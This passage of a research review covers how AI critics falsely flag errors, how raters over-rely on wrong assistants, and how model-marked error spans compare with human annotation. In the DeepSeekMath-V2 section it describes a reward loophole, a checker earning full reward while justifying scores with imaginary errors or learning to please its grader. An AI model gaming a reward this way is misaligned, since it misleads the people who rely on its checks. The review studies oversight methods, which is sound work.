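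They also found that models rejected more correct proofs when given a prompt from earlier work that requires a strict check of each step. They suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent gap.

Small tests can make differences between models look more reliable than they are. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models checked database queries for defects. The share of correct queries they called defective ranged from 47% for DeepSeek-R1 70B to none for o3-mini, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 15 queries.

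Some models miss real errors more often than they report false ones. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice a faulty premise in a request for a recommendation. Eleven models wrongly criticized only 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%), but they missed about half of the faulty premises in a matching set. False objections may have been rare because the benchmark tests proactive criticism, where the model has to raise the problem without being asked.

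In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic could agree or disagree with another model's answer. In every pairing tested, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they fabricated objections to correct ones. Critics don't have a fixed tendency to invent errors, and how often they do so seems to depend a good deal on their instructions.

### Choosing how many problems to report

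OpenAI's search procedure for CriticGPT, Force Sampling Beam Search, lets a developer adjust the balance between missed errors and false reports without retraining the critic. It builds a critique out of highlights, each of which is a quoted passage with a comment:

1. The software writes the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. It samples four versions.
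2. The reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software opens another quotation at the end of each of the two and samples four continuations of each, which makes eight new candidates. It scores these and again keeps the best two.
4. After two more rounds like the third step, the software has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates of various lengths.

The software then selects the candidate with the highest value of this expression:

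```
reward score + length modifier × number of highlights
```

The length modifier sets how much reward score the software will give up for one more highlight. Suppose the best candidates of each length have the made-up reward scores in the second column:

| Highlights | Reward score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.4 | Total, modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
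| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.5** | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | **2.2** | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | **3.1** |

The software selects the critique with two highlights when the modifier is 0. Raising the modifier to 0.6 makes it select the critique with five, even though the reward model scores that critique far lower.

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of about 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlights. They compared the settings on natural bugs, using the contractors' ratings. As the number of highlights rose, the critiques missed fewer severe problems but contained more hallucinations and nitpicks. A developer can choose any of the four points on this trade-off.

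Contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than the critic alone would have made at the same level of thoroughness. ChatGPT also became more thorough with the same search and reward model, but it wrote 4 to 7 highlights on average and never reached high precision.

The reward model's scores also helped in choosing answers. When OpenAI prioritized answers whose critiques had scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer hallucinations.

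These results come from code with known bugs, so they don't show how the search behaves on correct code. The first step forces a quotation, so every candidate contains at least one highlight. As the paper describes it, the procedure cannot return an empty critique. When OpenAI checked answers that raters had called flawless, it used the critic without the search.

Running a critic several times and combining the reports also trades precision for recall. Barkallah and colleagues combined the errors from up to eight runs, so each extra run could add real or false reports but not remove any. They also had another model screen out minor objections, and the user describes in words how strict it should be.

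*AdvancedMathBench* includes a critic that accepts a proof only if all eight of its runs find no fault. Using eight runs instead of one raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the false objections had been independent from run to run, the critic would have accepted only about 19% of the valid proofs (0.814⁸). The critic must have objected to mostly the same valid proofs each time, so repeating the check would not have exposed those objections as mistakes.

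Varying the prompt may work better. Naik and colleagues combined twelve checks that used eight different prompts and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight of the checks. This reduced both false rejections and false acceptances.

### Checking the criticism itself

A critic can learn to invent errors if its training rewards only the verdict. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this while training the proof checker for *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The checker lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close this score was to a mathematician's:

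```
reward = 1 − |checker's score − expert's score|
```

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because it omits a detail in step 4. A checker that gives it 0.5 because of an imaginary error in step 7 still gets the full reward. This loophole mainly concerns flawed proofs, because an imaginary error in a perfect proof would usually lower the score and reduce the checker's reward.

DeepSeek addressed this with a second-level check, which it calls meta-verification. Mathematicians graded a set of the checker's reports by whether the problems they described existed and justified the score. DeepSeek trained another model to predict these grades, from 0 to 1, and multiplied the checker's reward by the predicted grade, so a correct score justified only by imaginary problems should now receive no reward.

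The average grade of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the model that graded the reports had also supplied the reward, so the checker may partly have learned to write reports that this model grades highly.

DeepSeek then used the second-level check to label new proofs automatically. The checker reads each proof many times, and several second-level checks vote on every reported problem. A proof gets a low score only if the vote confirms enough of the reports that gave it that score. It gets full marks if the vote confirms none of the reported problems. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The approach relies on it being easier to confirm a specific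 reported problem than to find one.

*AdvancedMathBench* provides a more independent test, because its second-level model compares each report with an expert's notes on the same proof. The final measure is how often the critic's verdicts are right on 94 proofs kept out of training:

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
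| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| The same, with more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| The same, with repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |

Rewarding sound reasons helped the critic reject only a few more invalid proofs. It hardly helped the critic with valid proofs, which it rejected more often after training than before. The additional expert-labelled proofs made this worse because most of them were flawed. False rejections fell only when the researchers added about 1,200 correct proofs, made by repairing flawed ones. A critic that sees mostly flawed work in training seems to learn to expect flaws, and checking its reasons doesn't undo that.

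Another remedy is to make the critic confirm each flaw before reporting it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that does this and was tested on 21 research proofs. Ordinary prompts repeatedly led models to report nonexistent gaps in valid proofs. The agent accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs and found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid ones. It stopped at the other three valid proofs because of unstated conventions that the paper describes as truly ambiguous.

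For code, running tests can catch some false criticisms. When a model rejected a program and offered a corrected version, Jin and Chen ran both on tests. If the original passed and the correction behaved the same or worse, they overruled the rejection. On HumanEval, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the number of buggy programs accepted rose slightly. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which correct programs are meant to pass. A developer with tests that good would have less need of a critic, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

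### How much harm false criticism does in training

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the harm done by critics that miss errors with the harm done by critics that invent them, using descriptions of video clips. A model drafted each description, a trained expert critiqued it, and the model revised the draft in response. The researchers used this material to train Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write descriptions, judge which of two was better, and write critiques.

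They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the experts' critiques in one of three ways. Suppose a critique correctly points out that a man "is wearing black, not white":

- The inaccurate version changes this to "blue, not white". If the draft had no errors, Gemini added a false objection.
- The incomplete version leaves the correction out.
- The unconstructive version keeps the objection but removes the fix, so that it only points out that the man is not wearing white.

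The description and critique scores measure word overlap with the experts' reference versions. The judging score is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the revised description to the draft, and guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Descriptions | Judging | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Without the fix | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
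| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

Inaccurate critiques did the most harm on all three measures, and the model trained on them was no better than chance at judging. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because changing "black" to "blue" removes a true claim as well as adding a false one, so the inaccurate critiques were also incomplete. For descriptions, inaccurate and incomplete critiques differed by only 0.4 points. The critiques were also deliberately and heavily corrupted, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm an occasional false comment would do.

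The study also trained the model on critiques that Gemini had written after watching the videos. The scores were 12.7 for descriptions, 62.0% for judging and 26.2 for critiques, close to the results with experts' critiques that Gemini had damaged on purpose. Expert critiques gave better results after another expert had reviewed and corrected them. Before that review, the scores were 14.8, 73.1% and 35.7.

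## Experiments on when raters trust a wrong assistant

A false criticism does harm only if the rater accepts it. Raters over-rely on an assistant when they follow it even though it is wrong and do worse than they would have done alone. They under-rely on it when they ignore it even though it is right.

A single accuracy figure can hide how much an assistant helps people when it is right and misleads them when it is wrong. Suppose people judge 70% of items correctly by themselves. With an assistant, they judge 90% correctly when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If the assistant is right on 80 items out of 100, their accuracy rises to 78% and the assistant appears to help. If it is right on only 60, their accuracy falls to 66%, even though they treat its advice the same way. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind made this point in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, to explain why her team splits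 its results by whether the assistant was right.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues published those results in October 2025 in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge whether a single AI-written sentence was accurate.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

The 1,918 test sentences came from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

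The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, dropped the badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that produced that verdict. For example, if 33 runs remain and 20 produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence is 0.61.

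The assistant's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% of the time by majority vote (an appendix gives 84.7% for the vote). Replacing the people with the AI would therefore have raised accuracy, but a simple routing rule did better still:

```
if the AI's confidence is above 0.62:  use the AI's verdict
otherwise:                             use the raters' majority vote
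```

The rule sent people 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about 15%. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The combined accuracy over all the sentences was 89.3%. The overall gain is small because people gave only about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI on the 280 sentences. The gain may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences.

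Routing works only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also led by Jain, found that people were less accurate. The study used questions from nine sources, including science exams, long documents and records of possibly deceptive behaviour. Where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it answered 37.7% of the questions correctly and people answered 28.4%. Routing raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to confirm that difference. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

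### Ten groups of raters

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the assistant could still help people on the 280 sentences it judged worse than they did. One group of raters worked alone. Eight groups saw different selections from the assistant's output, which had five parts:

- the search results, with a short extract from each page
- the evidence, meaning the quotations the assistant had selected
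- its reasoning about each claim
- its verdict
- its confidence, such as "low (65%)"

The last group saw two opposed cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

The study reports the overall accuracies and the 61% in the table below. The other figures are rough estimates calculated from the study's regression results and the assistant's accuracy on these sentences.

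| What raters saw | Accuracy, assistant right | Accuracy, assistant wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 61% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 80% | 61–65% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 88% | 42% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed cases | 69% | 58% | 64.9% |

Reasoning with a verdict helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The change in overall accuracy depends on *a*, the share of cases in which the assistant is right:

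```
change = a × (gain when right) − (1 − a) × (loss when wrong)
```

With *a* at 0.605, a gain of about 17 points and a loss of about 19 nearly cancel out. If raters reacted the same way across all 1,918 sentences, where *a* is 0.877, the same display would appear to help raters a lot. Routing therefore affects which kind of help is best, because it sends people the cases where the assistant's argument is most likely to be wrong.

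A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters significantly less accurate when the assistant was wrong. With a verdict alone, accuracy was slightly lower, but not significantly. The two groups that saw reasoning, confidence or both without a verdict had no significant loss either. The combination seems to matter more than any one part.

### Why evidence misled people less

According to the researchers, evidence alone leads raters less, and so misleads them less. In their sample output, the sentence is about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, and the quotations state that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. A rater who sees only the quotations has to compare the two numbers, and so may notice if the assistant found the right pages but misread them. A rater who also sees the conclusion can skip the comparison, which saves effort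 but may let an error through if the conclusion is wrong.

Selecting the quotations seems to have helped raters, since those who saw only search results scored 68.7%, about the same as those without help. It also leaves the assistant some influence over raters. If the assistant selects quotations from only one side, a rater may reach the assistant's conclusion without seeing its verdict.

The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from reasoning with a verdict. The gain from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, which was not corrected for multiple comparisons even though the study compared nine kinds of help with no help. Evidence alone did not differ significantly from evidence with reasoning and a verdict. The harm from reasoning with a verdict had a p-value below 0.001 and appeared again in a second experiment.

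That experiment offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters who worked alone from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw reasoning and a verdict. Among raters offered the bonus, showing evidence raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, which was not a significant difference. Over-reliance persisted even though every display included a warning that the output could mislead raters and marked each verdict as possibly incorrect.

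### The combined result, and what practice changed

The researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and evidence. The majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when people rated the 280 sentences without help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

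Some of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice rather than the evidence, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, while the later round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In another wave of ratings, unassisted raters scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing to their majority vote gave 90.3%, so practice could account for about half of the gain.

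In this later wave, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and combined accuracy with evidence was 90.5%. The full display (evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence) lowered raters' individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the confidence score, the same display had no significant effect.

When raters are more accurate, a correct assistant can prevent fewer errors, and a wrong one can mislead them on more questions they would have judged correctly. This would explain the result whether individual raters improved or the better ones were more likely to return. The study attributes the higher scores to practice, but it did not assign practice at random. In either case, results from testing an assistant on newcomers may not hold for the experienced raters who use it later.

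### From verdicts on sentences to comments on places

A critic's comment typically gives both a verdict and a reason. The most similar display in the DeepMind study, reasoning with a verdict, misled people most. This gives some reason to expect that raters will accept many hallucinated critiques, and that a critic's explanations will make this worse by being convincing.

It also suggests that a critic could show an input and the program's output instead of arguing that the program mishandles a case. For a research report, the critic could place the disputed claim next to the passage in its source. The rater would still have to decide whether there was an error. The study did not test this with critiques, and the practised raters' results suggest that any benefit might fade.

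The comparison with critics has several weaknesses. The DeepMind raters had to decide whether one sentence was true, so the assistant's verdict answered the entire question. A critic's comment on a long program concerns one part of it, and the rater has to judge the rest without a verdict to copy. Also, when the assistant missed a false claim, it labeled the sentence accurate. A critic that misses a bug usually leaves the line without a comment, which may mislead raters less than explicit approval does.

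The raters were also crowd workers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, cautions that such workers may be especially susceptible to a model's suggestions and that specialists may behave differently. The specialists who checked research reports in Huang and colleagues' study did reject most of the agent's mistaken verdicts. But professional experience does not guarantee that raters will be this selective, since the developers in Tufano and colleagues' trial kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT reported, although many of these were correct but minor.

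A critic could also mark a passage without arguing that it is wrong. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators machine translations with possible errors highlighted but not explained. How well the highlights worked depended on the kind of text, the language and the translator's speed. Highlights based on other professionals' edits, meant as a best case, differed only modestly in effect from automatic ones. No kind of highlight consistently made translators faster. More accurate marks may therefore help people less than expected.

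### Trials with different results

Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could click to open two evidence documents. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty.

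| Explanation | Accepted correct verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, but explanations did change how people worked. People without one were more likely to open all the evidence (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups).

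This only partly contradicts the DeepMind results. Warren and colleagues had no group that judged the claims without the AI's verdict, so they could not measure whether the verdict made people's judgments worse. Participants also chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so they could reject it without deciding whether the claim was true. That option may have made them more cautious than raters who must give an answer.

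Xu and colleagues found no measurable harm from wrong suggestions. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second change was not significant. People did no worse than they had alone, so this pattern is not over-reliance under the stricter definition, although the paper calls it that. One reason they did no worse may be that they answered so few of the questions correctly without help that their accuracy had little room to fall. However, they tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

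The results on opposed arguments conflict more directly. DeepMind's raters gained nothing from seeing arguments for both sides, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19. Judges gave an answer, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds and then answered again. With two advisers on opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

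The single-adviser sessions measure how far an argument can move people. When the adviser correctly argued against a judge's wrong answer, 74.7% of judges ended up with the right one. When it wrongly argued against a correct answer, only 49.3% kept it. Judges could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. A critic that is usually right would do better on average than this adviser, but its mistaken comments might be just as persuasive.

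Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found the same contrast with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar scientific topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. However, the debate group started lower and had only about 90 people, so its final 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The evidence that debate moved people toward correct answers is stronger than the evidence that it made them good judges.

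Length may explain some of the disagreement. DeepMind's two cases contained twice as much text as the next-longest display, and the researchers suspected that raters had stopped reading. The researchers also hadn't trained their model to argue both sides. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people rejected a wrong AI answer an estimated 54% of the time when it was of medium length, 31% when it was long and 25% when it was short. These estimates have wide intervals, but they suggest that cutting a critic's explanation to a single line is not necessarily safer.

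Making people think before they accept AI output has not worked reliably either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two kinds of prompt on people checking an AI system's plans and drafts for errors. People given "what if" prompts judged most accurately, but those given prompts about the plan's assumptions judged less accurately than people given no prompts.

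## Error spans marked by language models and by human annotators

Trials with raters measure a critic together with the people who read its comments. To measure a critic by itself, researchers often have a model and a person independently mark errors in the same text, then compare the spans. Most of this work is on machine translation. WMT, a yearly conference on the subject, has collected human error marks for years and runs a competition to build systems that reproduce them.

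### Scoring one sentence

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" If a human annotator marks `I` and `Spanish` as separate errors, and a model marks `speak Spanish!` as a single error, the two annotations overlap on the word `Spanish`, which is 7 of the 14 characters in the model's span.

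For precision and recall, the human's marks count as the real errors. F1 combines the two:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The result depends on how the scorer counts:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans must match exactly | 0/1 | 0/2 | 0 |
| Any overlap counts as a match | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Count characters across the whole sentence | 7/14 | 7/8 | 0.64 |
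| Give each span equal weight, with partial credit | 7/14 | (7/7 + 0)/2 | 0.50 |

The model missed one of the two errors, but counting characters across the sentence almost hides the miss, because the missed error, `I`, is only one of the eight characters that the human marked. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, object to counting characters because annotators judge an error's severity regardless of its length, and they recommend the rule in the last row. They also found that a critic can raise its score under the any-overlap rule by marking more text. Lengthening four models' spans at both ends raised their scores, even though it made the locations less exact.

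Kasner and colleagues score spans in nearly the same way as in the last row. Their F1 has a lenient version, which ignores error categories, and a strict version, which requires them to match. If the human called `Spanish` a mistranslation and the model called its span a grammar error, the lenient F1 would still be 0.50, but the strict F1 would be 0.

None of these rules gives credit for a near miss. If a translation omits a word, one annotator may mark the word before the gap and another the word after it, and their F1 is 0 even though they noticed the same error. Kasner and colleagues therefore also report a measure called gamma, which finds the best alignment between two sets of spans and measures how far the aligned spans differ in position and category, corrected for chance. A gamma of 1 means perfect alignment, and it has no lower limit.

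Gamma is undefined if either annotator marks nothing, as an annotator should when a text has no errors. In these cases, Kasner and colleagues use a separate score, 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of spans the other annotator marked. The score is 1 if neither marked anything and 0.25 if one marked three spans.

Perrella and colleagues instead set F1 to 1 when neither annotator marks anything and to 0 when only one does. This is reasonable for a single text but can distort an average. In one WMT test set, 77% of the translations have no marked errors, so a critic that never marked anything would average 0.77. Pooling the spans from all the texts before calculating F1 prevents this, because its recall would then be 0. Perrella and colleagues compared 13 systems on WMT data, and the one that came first when they averaged over texts had a recall under 6% and came last with pooling.

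### Six models, three tasks

Kasner and colleagues, whose study Kasner and colleagues published in its final form in March 2026, compared models with people on three kinds of text:

| Task | Texts | Categories | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models wrote from data | 1,200 | 6 | Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test |
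| Errors in translations from English into nine languages | 2,854 | 2 (major and minor) | Professional translators |
| Propaganda techniques in news articles | 100 | 18 | Expert annotators |

Spotting propaganda is a different task from finding errors, but in both the annotator marks a passage and names what is wrong with it. The six models, all old by now, were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 (the 70-billion-parameter version), o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Each model received the annotation guidelines and returned a list of quoted passages, with a reason and a category for each.

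Without the guidelines, Llama's F1 on a development set fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Asking Llama to reason step by step first lowered F1 to 0.09. It then marked only 0.8 passages per text instead of 2.4, because it tended to leave out an error whenever its reasoning produced an argument against reporting it.

On the texts written from data, the strict F1 between DeepSeek-R1 and the crowd workers was 0.23, compared with 0.18 for Llama, a model of the same size without DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training. These scores are low, but the crowd workers did not agree much with one another either. On a subset that two people had annotated, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But on propaganda, the best model's gamma was 0.16, compared with 0.31 between experts. For translation, too few texts had two human annotations for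 a fair comparison.

Low agreement doesn't show whose annotations were wrong, so seven of the researchers judged 216 of the models' annotations from the data and propaganda tasks, without knowing which model had made each one. They found 49.5% correct and another 9.2% partly correct. Among the reasoning models' annotations, 56.4% were correct. They then judged 108 of the crowd workers' annotations in the same way and found 45.3% correct.

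This comparison is probably a little unfair to the models. Half of their annotations came from the propaganda task, which was hard for all of them, while all the human annotations came from the data task. The model sample also drew equally from every category, so rare kinds of error counted for more than they would in ordinary use. The check covers only precision, since nobody counted the errors that the people or the models missed.

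Many of the models' faulty annotations pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong category. Others marked harmless rounding as misleading. Some models misread the data, for example by claiming that it contained no wind speeds when it did. Occasionally a model, usually GPT-4o, marked a passage as an error but explained that the passage was correct.

Annotating 1,000 of the data-based texts cost about $500 with crowd workers, $10.50 with Claude and $3.60 with o3-mini. A crowd worker took 129 seconds per text on average, o3-mini 22 seconds and Claude 9. The models also wrote a reason for each annotation, which the crowd workers did not have to do.

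### How two annotators can be equally accurate and still disagree

Models and crowd workers were right about equally often but agreed little, which can happen when they mark different spans. Suppose a text has 10 real errors, and a person and a model each mark 6 spans, 3 of which are real errors. Both have a precision of 50%, even if they have no spans in common.

Suppose two annotators each mark 6 spans in a text with 10 real errors, and 3 of each annotator's spans are real errors. If both find the same 3 errors but make different mistakes, their F1 is 0.5, the highest it can be unless they also make some of the same mistakes. If each finds its 3 errors independently, they share only 0.9 spans on average, and their F1 falls to 0.15 even though each is as accurate as before.

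Differences over boundaries and categories lower the score further, even for correct annotations. Kasner and colleagues compared the model annotations they had judged correct with the human annotations. The overlap was 51% when they ignored the category and 24% when they required it to match.

### The gap at WMT25

The 2025 WMT competition covered 16 language pairs, including English–Chinese and English–Maasai. The organizers chose source texts they expected to be difficult and collected translations from around 20 systems for each pair. Annotators marked 14 pairs under the ESA protocol and two under MQM. Each translation in the ESA pairs received two annotations, so the organizers could score one as if it were a competing system.

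The scoring rule counted characters across the text and gave half credit if the severity was wrong. In the sentence about speaking Spanish, the F1 of 0.64 would fall to 0.32 if the human had marked `Spanish` as a major error and the model had marked its span as minor. Lavie and colleagues report significant gaps between automatic systems and people, and large differences between languages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study from Apple, reports scores of 9 to 13% for the best automatic systems and 47% for humans.

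That is an enormous gap, and some of it probably comes from the way the competition measured it. The Apple study ran four more models on the ESA part of the same data and scored them under two rules:

| Rule | Between two human annotations | Between a model and a human |
|---|---|---|
| Character overlap | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Any overlap counts | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |

The models' scores nearly double when any overlap counts as a match, so the models often marked the right place but drew different boundaries. The human score hardly changes, possibly because the same person annotated some translations twice and presumably drew the boundaries in much the same places both times. Perrella and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the two annotations of a translation came from different people.

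Egyptian Arabic also adds to the gap. The Apple study estimates that 60% of the translations into it were really in Modern Standard Arabic. Annotators had instructions to give such a translation a score of zero and a single error span, and they did so consistently. The models had the same instruction about the score but rated these texts highly because the translations were accurate. This failure is serious because a critic that ignores an explicit instruction about the required language would be a poor guide for raters. But it is one failure repeated many times, and if the annotator's span covers the whole text, a rule that counts characters gives it far more weight than an ordinary error.

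Perrella and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using older WMT data, in which three different annotators had marked each translation under MQM. They took one annotator's marks as the standard and scored the other two alongside four models, using their recommended rule and pooling the spans. The scores are F1 in percent:

| Test set | The two other annotators | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 and 41.3 | 31.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
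| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 29.9 (Qwen3 235B) |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The models came close to the human annotators in the two language pairs with Chinese but fell clearly short in English–German. However, these languages have plenty of training data, and the test sets had been public for years, so the models may have seen the answers. For a new text in a less common language, the gap is probably larger than in this table and smaller than in the WMT25 headline result.

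Models have the most trouble with small errors. On the 2023 data, the Apple study found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on major errors almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.43 compared with 0.45). Its score was about half the human one for minor errors (0.17 compared with 0.33), and for punctuation it was 0.04 compared with 0.28. This may not matter much to a rater who wants help with serious mistakes, but it matters a lot when comparing two good translations, which may differ only in minor errors.

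### Fine-tuning and answer formats

In their WMT25 entry, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 on public WMT data to predict error spans with their severities and categories. Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in another WMT25 entry, *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without fine-tuning it and worked on the format of its answers to recover the spans more accurately.

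The answer format matters because language models are bad at counting characters. When the Apple study asked its models for the start and end of each error, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words the model had quoted. An evaluation or reward based on the raw positions would have been mostly noise. The researchers therefore had to search the text for the quoted words and use the first match. This fixes most cases, but it may mark the wrong occurrence if the words appear more than once.

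Perrella and colleagues rescored the entries on the two MQM language pairs and added some prompted models of their own:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 17.4% | 31.5% | 22.4% |
| GemSpanEval, without reference translations | 16.3% | 28.6% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 21.5% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| XCOMET-XXL, an earlier trained system | 16.4% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
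| Yeom and colleagues' better-scoring entry | 37.3% | 12.0% | 18.2% |

GemSpanEval, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, scored close to a model almost nine times its size. It is hard to say how much fine-tuning contributed, because the ranking doesn't include an untuned Gemma 3. The version of GemSpanEval that used reference translations scored slightly lower than the version without them, at 19.8%.

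Yeom and colleagues' system had by far the highest precision but missed most of the errors that people had marked. In their own test, on a cleaned-up version of the 2024 data, it scored about 27 and XCOMET-XXL about 17, whereas here the two score about the same. The two tests use different data and scoring rules, so the earlier lead may have been specific to that test. Despite its unremarkable F1, a system whose marks match a human's twice as often could still be the better assistant for a rater who has to check every comment.

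### WMT26 and newer systems

The 2026 competition fixed several of these problems. According to WMT (2026), it uses the scoring rule that Perrella and colleagues recommend, with a minor error counting a quarter as much as a major one. It has a field for omissions, which leave no text to mark, and a separate contest for recognizing translations without errors. It covers 21 language pairs, and the planned baselines include Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that human annotators marked 561,481 error spans across 48 translation systems. But on December 4, more than a month after the conference, the task's page still listed no results.

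The Apple study, from October 2026, is therefore the more useful guide to recent models, though none of the four models it tested is among the strongest of late 2026. The newest, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 0.18 for character overlap on the WMT25 data, hardly better than the three models from 2025. The researchers turned off its reasoning, so it might score higher with reasoning on.

The separate task of identifying error-free translations may also be hard for people. In the 2023 data, which had long segments, human annotators agreed on which translations were error-free with an F1 of only 0.10. Over several paragraphs, one annotator will usually find a small imperfection that another lets pass. A reward for answers that draw no comments would depend on this judgment of whether a text has any errors.

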